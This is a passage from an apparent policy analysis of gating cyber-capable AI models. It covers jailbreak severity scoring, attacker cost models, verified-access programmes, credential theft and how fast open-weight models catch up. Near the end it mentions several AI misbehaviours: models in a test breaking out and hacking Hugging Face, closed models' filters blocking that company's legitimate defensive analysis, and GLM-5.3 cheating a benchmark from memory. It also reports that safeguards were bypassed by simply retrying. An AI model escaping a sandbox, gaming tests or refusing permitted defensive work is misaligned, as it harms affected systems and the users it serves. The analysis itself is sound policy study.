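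The scale is better than arguing about whether somebody has "jailbroken" a model, because it measures what an attacker gains, which is what matters. But the result depends almost entirely on the first axis, and the draft lets the scorer choose the tools for comparison. If the developer does the scoring, it can end the process by finding one other model that gives the same answer. Developers would have a clear incentive to look hard for such a model, especially after June.

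Even an honest scorer could find it hard to decide whether other developers' jailbroken models count as existing tools. Suppose that only a jailbroken Grok can match what a jailbroken Fable produces. FAR.AI's results suggest that an attacker could get a jailbroken Grok for $24, so it is realistic to count it. But if every developer counted the others' jailbroken models, two equally dangerous jailbreaks could both be scored as harmless because each matches the other. Anthropic's own releases also affect the baseline, since it included several Claude models in the June comparison. A stronger Opus with weaker safeguards would lower the severity score of a Fable jailbreak without making anyone safer.

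An outside body could set the baseline instead by keeping a dated list of what public models and tools can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a plausible candidate. Anthropic has promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and to share new safeguards with them for independent testing. The list would need frequent updates and would also help in deciding when to narrow a gate.

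Adding the scores together creates a more technical problem. Suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A jailbreak that lets experts find a flaw nothing else can find, but that works only on that flaw, is hard to use and is secret, scores 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. Another that helps experts only slightly, but works on everything at the first try and is all over the internet, scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. The scale rates the second as far worse, although it may do little damage. Reviewers can raise the first score, and Anthropic's list of reasons for doing so covers this case, but they can't lower the second. A developer that follows the scale would rush to block something of little use to attackers, and harmless users would get more false positives.

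Multiplying the scores would give more sensible results in that case, since a small gain remains small however many people have it. But any zero would make the whole product zero, so a secret jailbreak for one flaw in a national power grid's software could wrongly be scored as harmless.

The scale also gives little weight to novices. Capability gain depends on whether the jailbreak helps experts "and not only novices", but many criminals are novices. If a jailbroken model lets thousands of them do what any competent hacker can already do with free tools, the total harm could be large even though no expert has gained anything. The scale also doesn't measure how likely the developer is to notice an attack in progress, which Anthropic relies on heavily. And it covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks, so it wouldn't count misuse of Mythos by an approved user who doesn't need to bypass anything.

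In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level on the severity scale, so the statement does not rule out a high-severity jailbreak.

### What it means for a filter to hold

Anthropic says that probably no developer today can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak for Fable eventually. It aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch people before they can use them on a large scale. A filter can therefore be useful even though people sometimes get past it.

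Narrowness matters because most serious attacks take many steps. Suppose an attack needs ten answers from the model and a jailbreak gets each one past the filter 80% of the time. If the filter checks each answer separately, the chance of getting all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. This may be why the AI Security Institute got single answers within hours but never a complete long attack. An attacker can retry the steps that fail, but every retry takes time and gives the developer another chance to detect the attack.

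Cost and speed of repair work together. For someone who wants money, a jailbreak is worth finding only if

G × T > K

where K is the cost of finding it, G is what the attacker earns from it per day, and T is the number of days before the developer closes it. Take K as $14,000, the least that FAR.AI thought a universal jailbreak for Fable would cost, and suppose that G is $1,000. The attacker breaks even after 14 days. If the developer closes the jailbreak after seven, the attacker loses $7,000. Halving the repair time discourages this attacker exactly as much as doubling the cost of the search would, and it may well be easier to do.

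To shorten T, Anthropic has opened a programme for security researchers to report possible jailbreaks and is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels day and night. It has also promised to start putting temporary fixes in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. The June case gives only a rough idea of its speed. Fable was back 19 days after the directive, but Anthropic spent part of that time negotiating with the government, and nobody could use the jailbreak while the model was off.

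K falls quickly if attackers share what they find. A hundred criminals splitting the cost of a $14,000 jailbreak would pay $140 each, although the developer might notice a hundred users sooner than one. If someone posts the jailbreak online, everyone else can use it for almost nothing, which is why discoverability belongs in the severity scale.

Fixing jailbreaks quickly gives much less protection against someone who needs the model's help only once. A ransomware gang loses income when its jailbreak stops working, but a person who has already learned the missing step for making a dangerous virus keeps that knowledge. A filter for biology therefore has to hold at the first attempt, so a longer search for jailbreaks or a wider safety margin is worth more than a quick fix afterwards.

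## Giving verified users the gated capability

Someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to patch the code, or may have stolen it and want to break into its owner's network. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this example and announces that the company will start verifying users' identities. As with other dual-use requests, a classifier can't tell the two users apart by their words. Asking them wouldn't help either, since an attacker can claim to be a security tester.

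### What a credential adds

Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the usual safeguards lack trustworthy information about the user. Unlearning removes knowledge for every user, including virologists. Refusal training and filters can consider who seems to be asking and why, but they infer this from what the user writes, and an attacker can lie. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful question about viruses into several ordinary ones about antibodies, which a developer can't refuse without refusing students too.

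Wybitul proposes getting the information from a source that is harder to fake:

1. The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology or advanced cybersecurity, and publishes the credential that each one requires.
2. A classifier assigns the model's answer to a category.
3. The system checks whether the user holds the credential for that category.

Most answers would need no credential, but high-risk ones would require proof that the user belongs to a recognised institution, such as a work email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. An outside identity company would check this proof. If an answer was classified as high-risk with high confidence, an unverified user would get a refusal that named the missing credential. In borderline cases, the model would still answer, and the system would log the exchange for review. The model would refuse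 plainly harmful requests even from verified users.

A simple calculation shows what this can achieve. In the earlier example, a filter flagged 99 of 100 malicious requests along with 19,998 harmless ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people who could pass a check sent 30% of the harmless flagged requests and 1% of the malicious ones. Opening the gate to them would satisfy about 6,000 legitimate requests and let through one more malicious request. The leakage becomes

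L = (1 − d) + d × v

where d is the share of malicious requests that the filter catches and v is the share of those whose senders can pass the check. With d at 0.99 and v at 0.01, leakage rises from 1% to about 2%. With v at 0.1 it would be about 11%, and no improvement to the filter could make up for that. Unfortunately, v is very hard to measure, because an attacker who passes the check looks like a customer.

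Wybitul leaves open which credentials to require, how finely to divide the categories, and how to protect users' privacy. Wybitul also accepts that some people will find credentials harder to get than others. Even if these open questions were settled, the paper's title would overstate what credentials can do, because they show who a person is but not what the person intends. A university email address, for example, does little to distinguish a careful virologist from a resentful one.

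### How the current programmes work

Anthropic began in April 2026 by picking organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. In June the company added about 150 more. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says these included power, water and healthcare companies, and that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had reportedly joined. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) put the total that month at more than 200 companies and governments.

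Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which at first relaxed the safeguards only on its weaker Opus and Sonnet models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced in October that the program would also cover Mythos, in three tiers. Glasswing's members are moving into the highest tier.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals had to verify their identity, and teams that needed more access were admitted only by invitation. By April the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI also gave the most thoroughly checked users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse fewer security requests. In August it introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

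The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and on the Daybreak rules that OpenAI publishes for applicants:

| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID for individuals, business registration for organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations (up to 75 users each) | Evidence of professional testing work, background checks on staff, company-controlled devices | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development |
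| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations (up to 25 users each) | In-depth review together with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity check; individuals also need a hardware security key | Similar defensive work, on some models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Review of the organisation and its planned work | Advanced security tests, models trained for cybersecurity |

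Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and its biology safeguards stay on for security teams. OpenAI requires further approval for its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and accepts requests to it only from approved internet addresses. Both companies limit approved users to systems those users own or have permission to test.

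Anthropic keeps participants' data to check for misuse, unless a customer already has an exemption. OpenAI lets some customers use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention if they set up its Private Safety Processing system. Both companies can disable accounts. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A company that adds too many users to one of Anthropic's capped tiers loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit.

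Users can also lose access when they have done nothing wrong. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and invited those users to apply again, without promising to readmit them. Its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

Biologists have had less to apply for. When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted seats, it told biologists and chemists that they would still be limited to Opus models. At the time, it was setting up access to Mythos-class models with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants. By November, researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has its own biology programme and checks applicants' identity and affiliation, and whether the proposed research fits their institution's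 mission.

Checking a user's purpose is harder in biology than in cybersecurity. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. A bank can give that permission for its own network. Nobody has that kind of authority over a virus, so a programme for biologists has to rely more on their institution's reputation and its supervision of staff.

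### Broad access or a chosen few

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about who should get access. OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that it would rely on clear criteria and increasingly automatic identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, as saying, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". Anthropic was then giving Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations it had chosen.

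Starting with the smaller group makes sense because the developer knows little about what people will do with a new capability, and a few well-placed defenders can protect almost everyone. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic reported the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it for all their users. Giving a thousand more people access to the model would have added little to that repair, and Anthropic would have had a thousand more accounts to monitor.

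Broad access matters more later, when the main suppliers have fixed their systems and the remaining flaws are in systems that smaller teams maintain. But an identity check alone is a weak reason to trust someone. It lets in any attacker with a genuine passport and no record, and helps mainly by making them easier to find afterwards.

The companies' access policies have since become more similar, and in one respect they have reversed. An independent researcher who qualifies for Defense Access can now use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model of that class, with some of its cyber safeguards relaxed. In OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the same researcher gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but only the standard version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals can't apply for Red. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", so it judges applicants' importance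 as well as verifying their identity.

Approval can be quick for those who qualify. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic the same afternoon. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but says Red Team decisions are taking longer because of high demand.

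### When the government approves the customers

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 from 26 June 2026 until its general release on 9 July, and during that time the US government had a say in who could use the model at all. Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to stagger the release, and that the company planned to start with 20 partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback.

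The White House disputed this account. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted", and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licences for AI models. OpenAI also called the arrangement voluntary, but objected to it as a long-term practice. However, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to cut off Fable and Mythos only two weeks before the preview, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat a request as optional.

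The government had some grounds for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had made its largest gains in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests on Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an exploit but didn't produce a working one, and OpenAI placed it below its own threshold for critical danger. A short pause while officials ran their own tests would have been reasonable. Choosing customers one by one was a poor way to create that pause, because it withheld the whole model over one skill.

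Roytburg and Nolan also report the more general objection that an informal system with no published criteria and no appeal lets officials favour some companies over others. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's recent use of its powers a "backdoor licensing regime". The danger would be greater if the practice lasted, since a company that needed approval for its next model would hesitate to criticise the officials who grant it.

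Government review is easier to justify for a narrow tier such as Specialized Access, because few organisations need it and those that officials turn down can still use the lower tiers. Officials may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which no AI company could discover from a business registration.

### Stolen, borrowed and genuine credentials

The first known failure of Anthropic's restricted access came on the day it announced Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview that day and then used it regularly. The report relied on documents and one source, who also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used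 that person's credentials. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had guessed where to find the model from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and told SiliconANGLE (2026) that it had no indication the activity had spread beyond the supplier. The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking, so the known damage was small. But they still had access when Bloomberg reported the story two weeks later, so any monitoring in place had not stopped them. Checks on Glasswing's members couldn't have prevented this, because the contractor was not a member.

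Thieves can also use an approved customer's account directly. In 2025 Microsoft took legal action over stolen access to its Azure OpenAI service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. The usual target is an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer, so anyone who copies the key can pose as that customer. Anthropic therefore requires Defense Access users to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier. OpenAI's hardware keys serve a similar purpose, since a thief can't copy a physical device remotely.

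No large programme can expect to keep every account safe. Suppose that 200 organisations have 25 approved users each, and that one user in 1,000 loses control of an account in a given year. The chance that at least one account falls into the wrong hands is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

Caps on users slightly limit the damage a thief can do with a stolen account before anyone notices. Monitoring helps more, particularly if it compares each account with its past behaviour. For example, a hospital's security team that suddenly starts writing exploits for bank software should stand out.

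Insiders are harder to spot because attacking systems is part of their normal work. Red Team Access requires background checks and covers only people on the team named in the application. These measures would deter an opportunist, but a tester with a clean record and a grudge would pass them. That tester could present an attack on a former employer as authorised work, and the model can't check with the target.

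An intelligence service could also set up a firm that looks legitimate. Anthropic accepts a small testing firm that has been registered for a year, has public information about its services, employs two certified testers, and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. Real firms can reasonably meet these requirements, but a patient government could too. Tougher requirements would exclude more small, honest firms long before they became hard for such a government to meet.

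Sometimes the approved user is a government. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos for cyberattacks, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. The government also used Anthropic's technology defensively. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that the tool broke into almost all of those systems "not in weeks but in hours".

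If the NSA report is accurate, nobody bypassed the gate. Anthropic may regard such work as a legitimate use by an allied government, while the owner of the foreign network would surely consider it harm. Whether this use counts as leakage therefore depends partly on whose harm the developer counts, which can't be determined by checking a user's credentials.

### Who waits longest

Glasswing's first members got a Mythos-class model in April, and independent researchers could apply for one in October. On Anthropic's shortest estimate, similar capabilities could already have been widely available by then. The early members, which include several of the world's richest companies, also shared up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers maintain much of the software those companies use.

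Putting the large suppliers first was defensible, but open-source maintainers are often the only people who can fix their own code. Maintainers fare better under the current tiers. A maintainer with a passport and a phone can apply for Defense Access, although only organisations can apply for exploit development.

Nationality is a harder barrier. Glasswing's June expansion covered organisations in more than fifteen countries, but ten days later the export controls shut out every foreign national, and US organisations got Mythos 5 back first. More than 100 security experts and executives protested in a letter, the Associated Press reported. They wrote that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that taking away the best defensive tools without good reason was dangerous. OpenAI still doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. A foreign power company that wants Specialized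 Access from Anthropic has to go through a review involving the US government, and it may not want to tell that government about weaknesses in its grid.

Both companies are trying to reach small organisations through intermediaries. Under OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), security firms and consultancies such as CrowdStrike, Accenture and NCC Group use the restricted models on their customers' behalf and keep the access themselves. Anthropic permits a similar service if the customer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A clinic with no security team could benefit more from this than from its own account, but it would have to hire such a firm, which hospitals in poor countries may not be able to afford.

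### Should the seller decide?

*Asymmetry by Design*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the underlying idea differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than attackers can get it. While a capability is scarce, some version of this is clearly better than shutting defenders out or letting everyone in. But an AI company isn't necessarily the right judge of who counts as a defender.

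Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Access to a model had become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent and data. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, were launch partners of Glasswing, and smaller rivals outside the programme had to compete with them using weaker models. Anthropic also has a security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI sells a Daybreak security suite, so each may be deciding whether to give a competitor access.

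There is little public evidence that either company has abused this position. Anthropic now lists in detail what an applicant can submit, including the certificates it recognises, which makes favouritism harder than when the company chose at its own discretion. But rejected applicants cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. Developers have a fair reason to keep some of their checks secret, since a full explanation would teach impostors how to pass. An outside reviewer could see the evidence in confidence and overrule bad decisions, under rules approved by a regulator, as the US drug regulator does for the certification of prescribers and pharmacies. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over security projects on the scale of Glasswing, and hearing appeals would be a modest first task for it.

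## How fast open-weight models catch up

Checking users makes sense only while a capability is scarce. Once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone Anthropic or OpenAI has turned away can download it and use it without applying for access. The replication lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a gated model and its first appearance in an ungated one. This lag largely determines how fast s falls in the earlier formula, and so how long a gate is worth keeping.

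### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure the lag by matching scores. They give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the earliest closed model that did equally well on them, and count the months between the two releases:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the closed model it equals

How fast open-weight models catch up depends heavily on the tasks. Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and published estimates put it three to seven months behind the frontier. The table draws on *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis; *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

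| Tasks | Closed model that GLM-5.2 equals | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Artificial Analysis index) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| Cybersecurity (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

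A general index averages many skills, so it can hide a large difference in one of them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 60 points on a general index. But on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% according to Z.ai, and Kimi K3 scored 32% in a government test.

An open model's lag in general ability can overstate or understate its lag in cybersecurity. CAISI puts GLM-5.2 two months further behind in general ability than in cybersecurity. For the newest models, the general lag is the shorter one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3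 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cybersecurity tests. A developer that used the general lag to time its cybersecurity gate might lift it two or three months too soon.

Public tests also tend to understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Models may have seen the public questions, or the code behind them, during training. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of those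 runs the model had already found the flaw, so it would not necessarily have failed all of them without that code. Closed models also reconstruct code from memory, but nobody knows whether this inflates the scores of open and closed models equally.

Old tests can also hide a gap, because two models that both score near the maximum look the same even if one is far better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that this is partly why some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The difference became clear when harder tests such as ExploitBench came out. Z.ai advertises GLM-5.3 as the best model on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, but Epoch AI suspects that leading models already score near the maximum on it. An open-weight model could therefore show no lag on CyberGym and still be far behind at writing exploits, the skill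 developers most want to withhold.

### The British tests of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI published the most careful measurement of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity. It used two methods to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two candidates for best open-weight model at hacking.

The short tasks covered skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so it could compare the results with those of older models. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months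 older.

The long test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the best model at hacking.

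AISI's headline figure of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2; V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks. A gate should be judged against the best open model, since an attacker can download whichever is strongest. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

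Open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests. The lag seems to have shrunk since then, but the old and new ranges overlap, and a single strong release, open or closed, could change the figure by months.

The open models were also cheaper. AISI compared what each pair of similar models cost at the developers' advertised prices, counting only the short tasks that both models solved every time:

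| Comparison | Closed model, per task | Open model, per task | Closed model, per long attack | Open model, per long attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | About $85 | About $46 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | About $85 | $1.19 |

An attacker could attempt about 70 long attacks with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Retrying helps if the model fails by chance but not if it is incapable of the task, so the low price makes up for only part of the lag.

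AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

### Kimi K3 in the same tests

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment came out between those dates. It found K3 better than GLM-5.2 and far behind the leading American models. The Decoder gives the American average on ExploitBench that appears in the table:

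| Model | ExploitBench score | Chrome flaws that gave full code execution (of 41) | Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 | 17 |
| Leading US models | 76% | 20 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, the most serious outcome the test measures, in which the exploit lets an attacker run any program on the target. It did complete the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six or seven out of ten. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

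The average of 17 steps makes K3 look closer to the leaders than it was, because the later steps, according to TechInformed, take longer and require more specialist knowledge. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones. It had a route deliberately built into it, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so the table compares the public version of K3 with versions of the American models that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to almost nobody. A member of the public who asks Fable for an exploit gets an answer from Opus 4.8 at best, and Opus 4.8 scored 40% on ExploitBench in Anthropic's tests, which is much closer to K3's score.

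Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests a lag of about half a year on a different set of long attacks. No publicly evaluated model had completed any of these attacks by the end of 2025. Closed models began to complete them in early 2026, and K3 was the first open-weight model to do so. On Irregular's hardest suite, which requires finding new flaws in real targets, K3 made progress but completed nothing.

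Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own exploit test in October, even though the company had cut hacking material from its training. The test doesn't show which earlier closed model K3.1 Pro matches, so it can't be used to estimate how far K3.1 Pro lags behind closed models.

### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

AISI warned in July that its figures couldn't predict how long open models would take to match the jump that came with Mythos Preview in April. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and estimated that the jump put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, and that no other model had done so on any of them in the same setup.

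If open models had stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, doing so between March and June 2027. By the end of August 2026, GLM-5.3 was much closer to matching it than it would have been on that schedule.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and considered it so good at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks. Baptista and Chen give the company's own comparison with Mythos 5, which is modestly better than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a separate timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours added 25 tasks for GLM-5.3 and 66 for Mythos 5, so more time alone won't close the gap.

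Anthropic's researchers nevertheless write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models of the kind they had warned about "have now arrived". They say GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic has a commercial reason to call a free rival dangerous, but the claim is more believable because it also weakens the case for Anthropic's own gate.

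GLM-5.3, an open model, can now build complete exploits on its own, so open models took less than five months to catch up with Mythos Preview in the kind of capability they have. The scores don't show that any open model is as good at it as Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 trails closed models by Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months, counted back from August, it is level with those of January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Irregular's results are harder to compare. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long attacks (23%) at least once, while Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on the same suite under a much tougher measure, an average over all runs.

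For many attacks, it is enough that a model has the relevant kind of capability. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An attacker would still have to lure Firefox users to a malicious web page, and the model's skill at writing exploits does little to help with that.

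The lag is shorter for finding flaws, and perhaps close to zero. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than searching a whole program for it. Still, in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw that other tools had missed. A single lag for "cybersecurity" would combine finding flaws with writing exploits, which call for different decisions about the gate.

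Z.ai also tried to gate GLM-5.3, saying that only verified users would get the most sensitive functions, through a trusted access programme. Such a programme can't control what people do with downloaded weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

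It is too early to know how much harm has followed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April. The reason given was that little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in popular software, known as "Black October", followed, along with more reports of hacks. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it. The disclosures don't settle the question, because reported flaws can be fixed.

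Defenders can use open models too, and sometimes have to. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test with their safeguards off broke out and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their filters blocked the work because it involved sending real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. In the earlier formula, c, the monthly loss to legitimate users, is constant. But an open model good enough for defenders reduces c as well as s, so a gate may remain worthwhile slightly longer than the fall in s alone would suggest.

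### Does a filter slow down copying?

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, could shorten the lag, but less so for skills that a filter keeps out of those answers. The Decoder suggested this might explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on exploits even though it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at launch.

The explanation assumes that Moonshot copied Claude, as Kratsios alleged in July. Kratsios wrote that the company had "developed a sophisticated internal platform" to distill American models on a large scale, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible. Researchers at the company Graphistry raised a similar suspicion about Z.ai, suggesting that its GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*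 (2026).

People who know the field well doubt that copying explains so much. Uren quotes Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, as writing that K3's performance can't "be explained away by distillation". Lambert also thinks the effect of distillation is overstated and is shrinking as training methods change. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls, which would help explain K3's strength.

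The dates also make a large role for Fable less likely. The model was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days to collect answers before it launched K3. That was enough time to gather a lot of text, but it came very late in K3's development. Moonshot could have copied older Claude models for longer, but Opus 4.6 had no filter that blocked cybersecurity requests, so Moonshot would not have had to get around one to collect its hacking answers.

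The usual lag behind the leading models may be enough to explain why K3 failed to achieve full code execution, and its developers may also have spent more effort on other skills. Almost every model except Mythos Preview had failed at the same task a few months earlier, including closed models from companies with no need to copy Anthropic.

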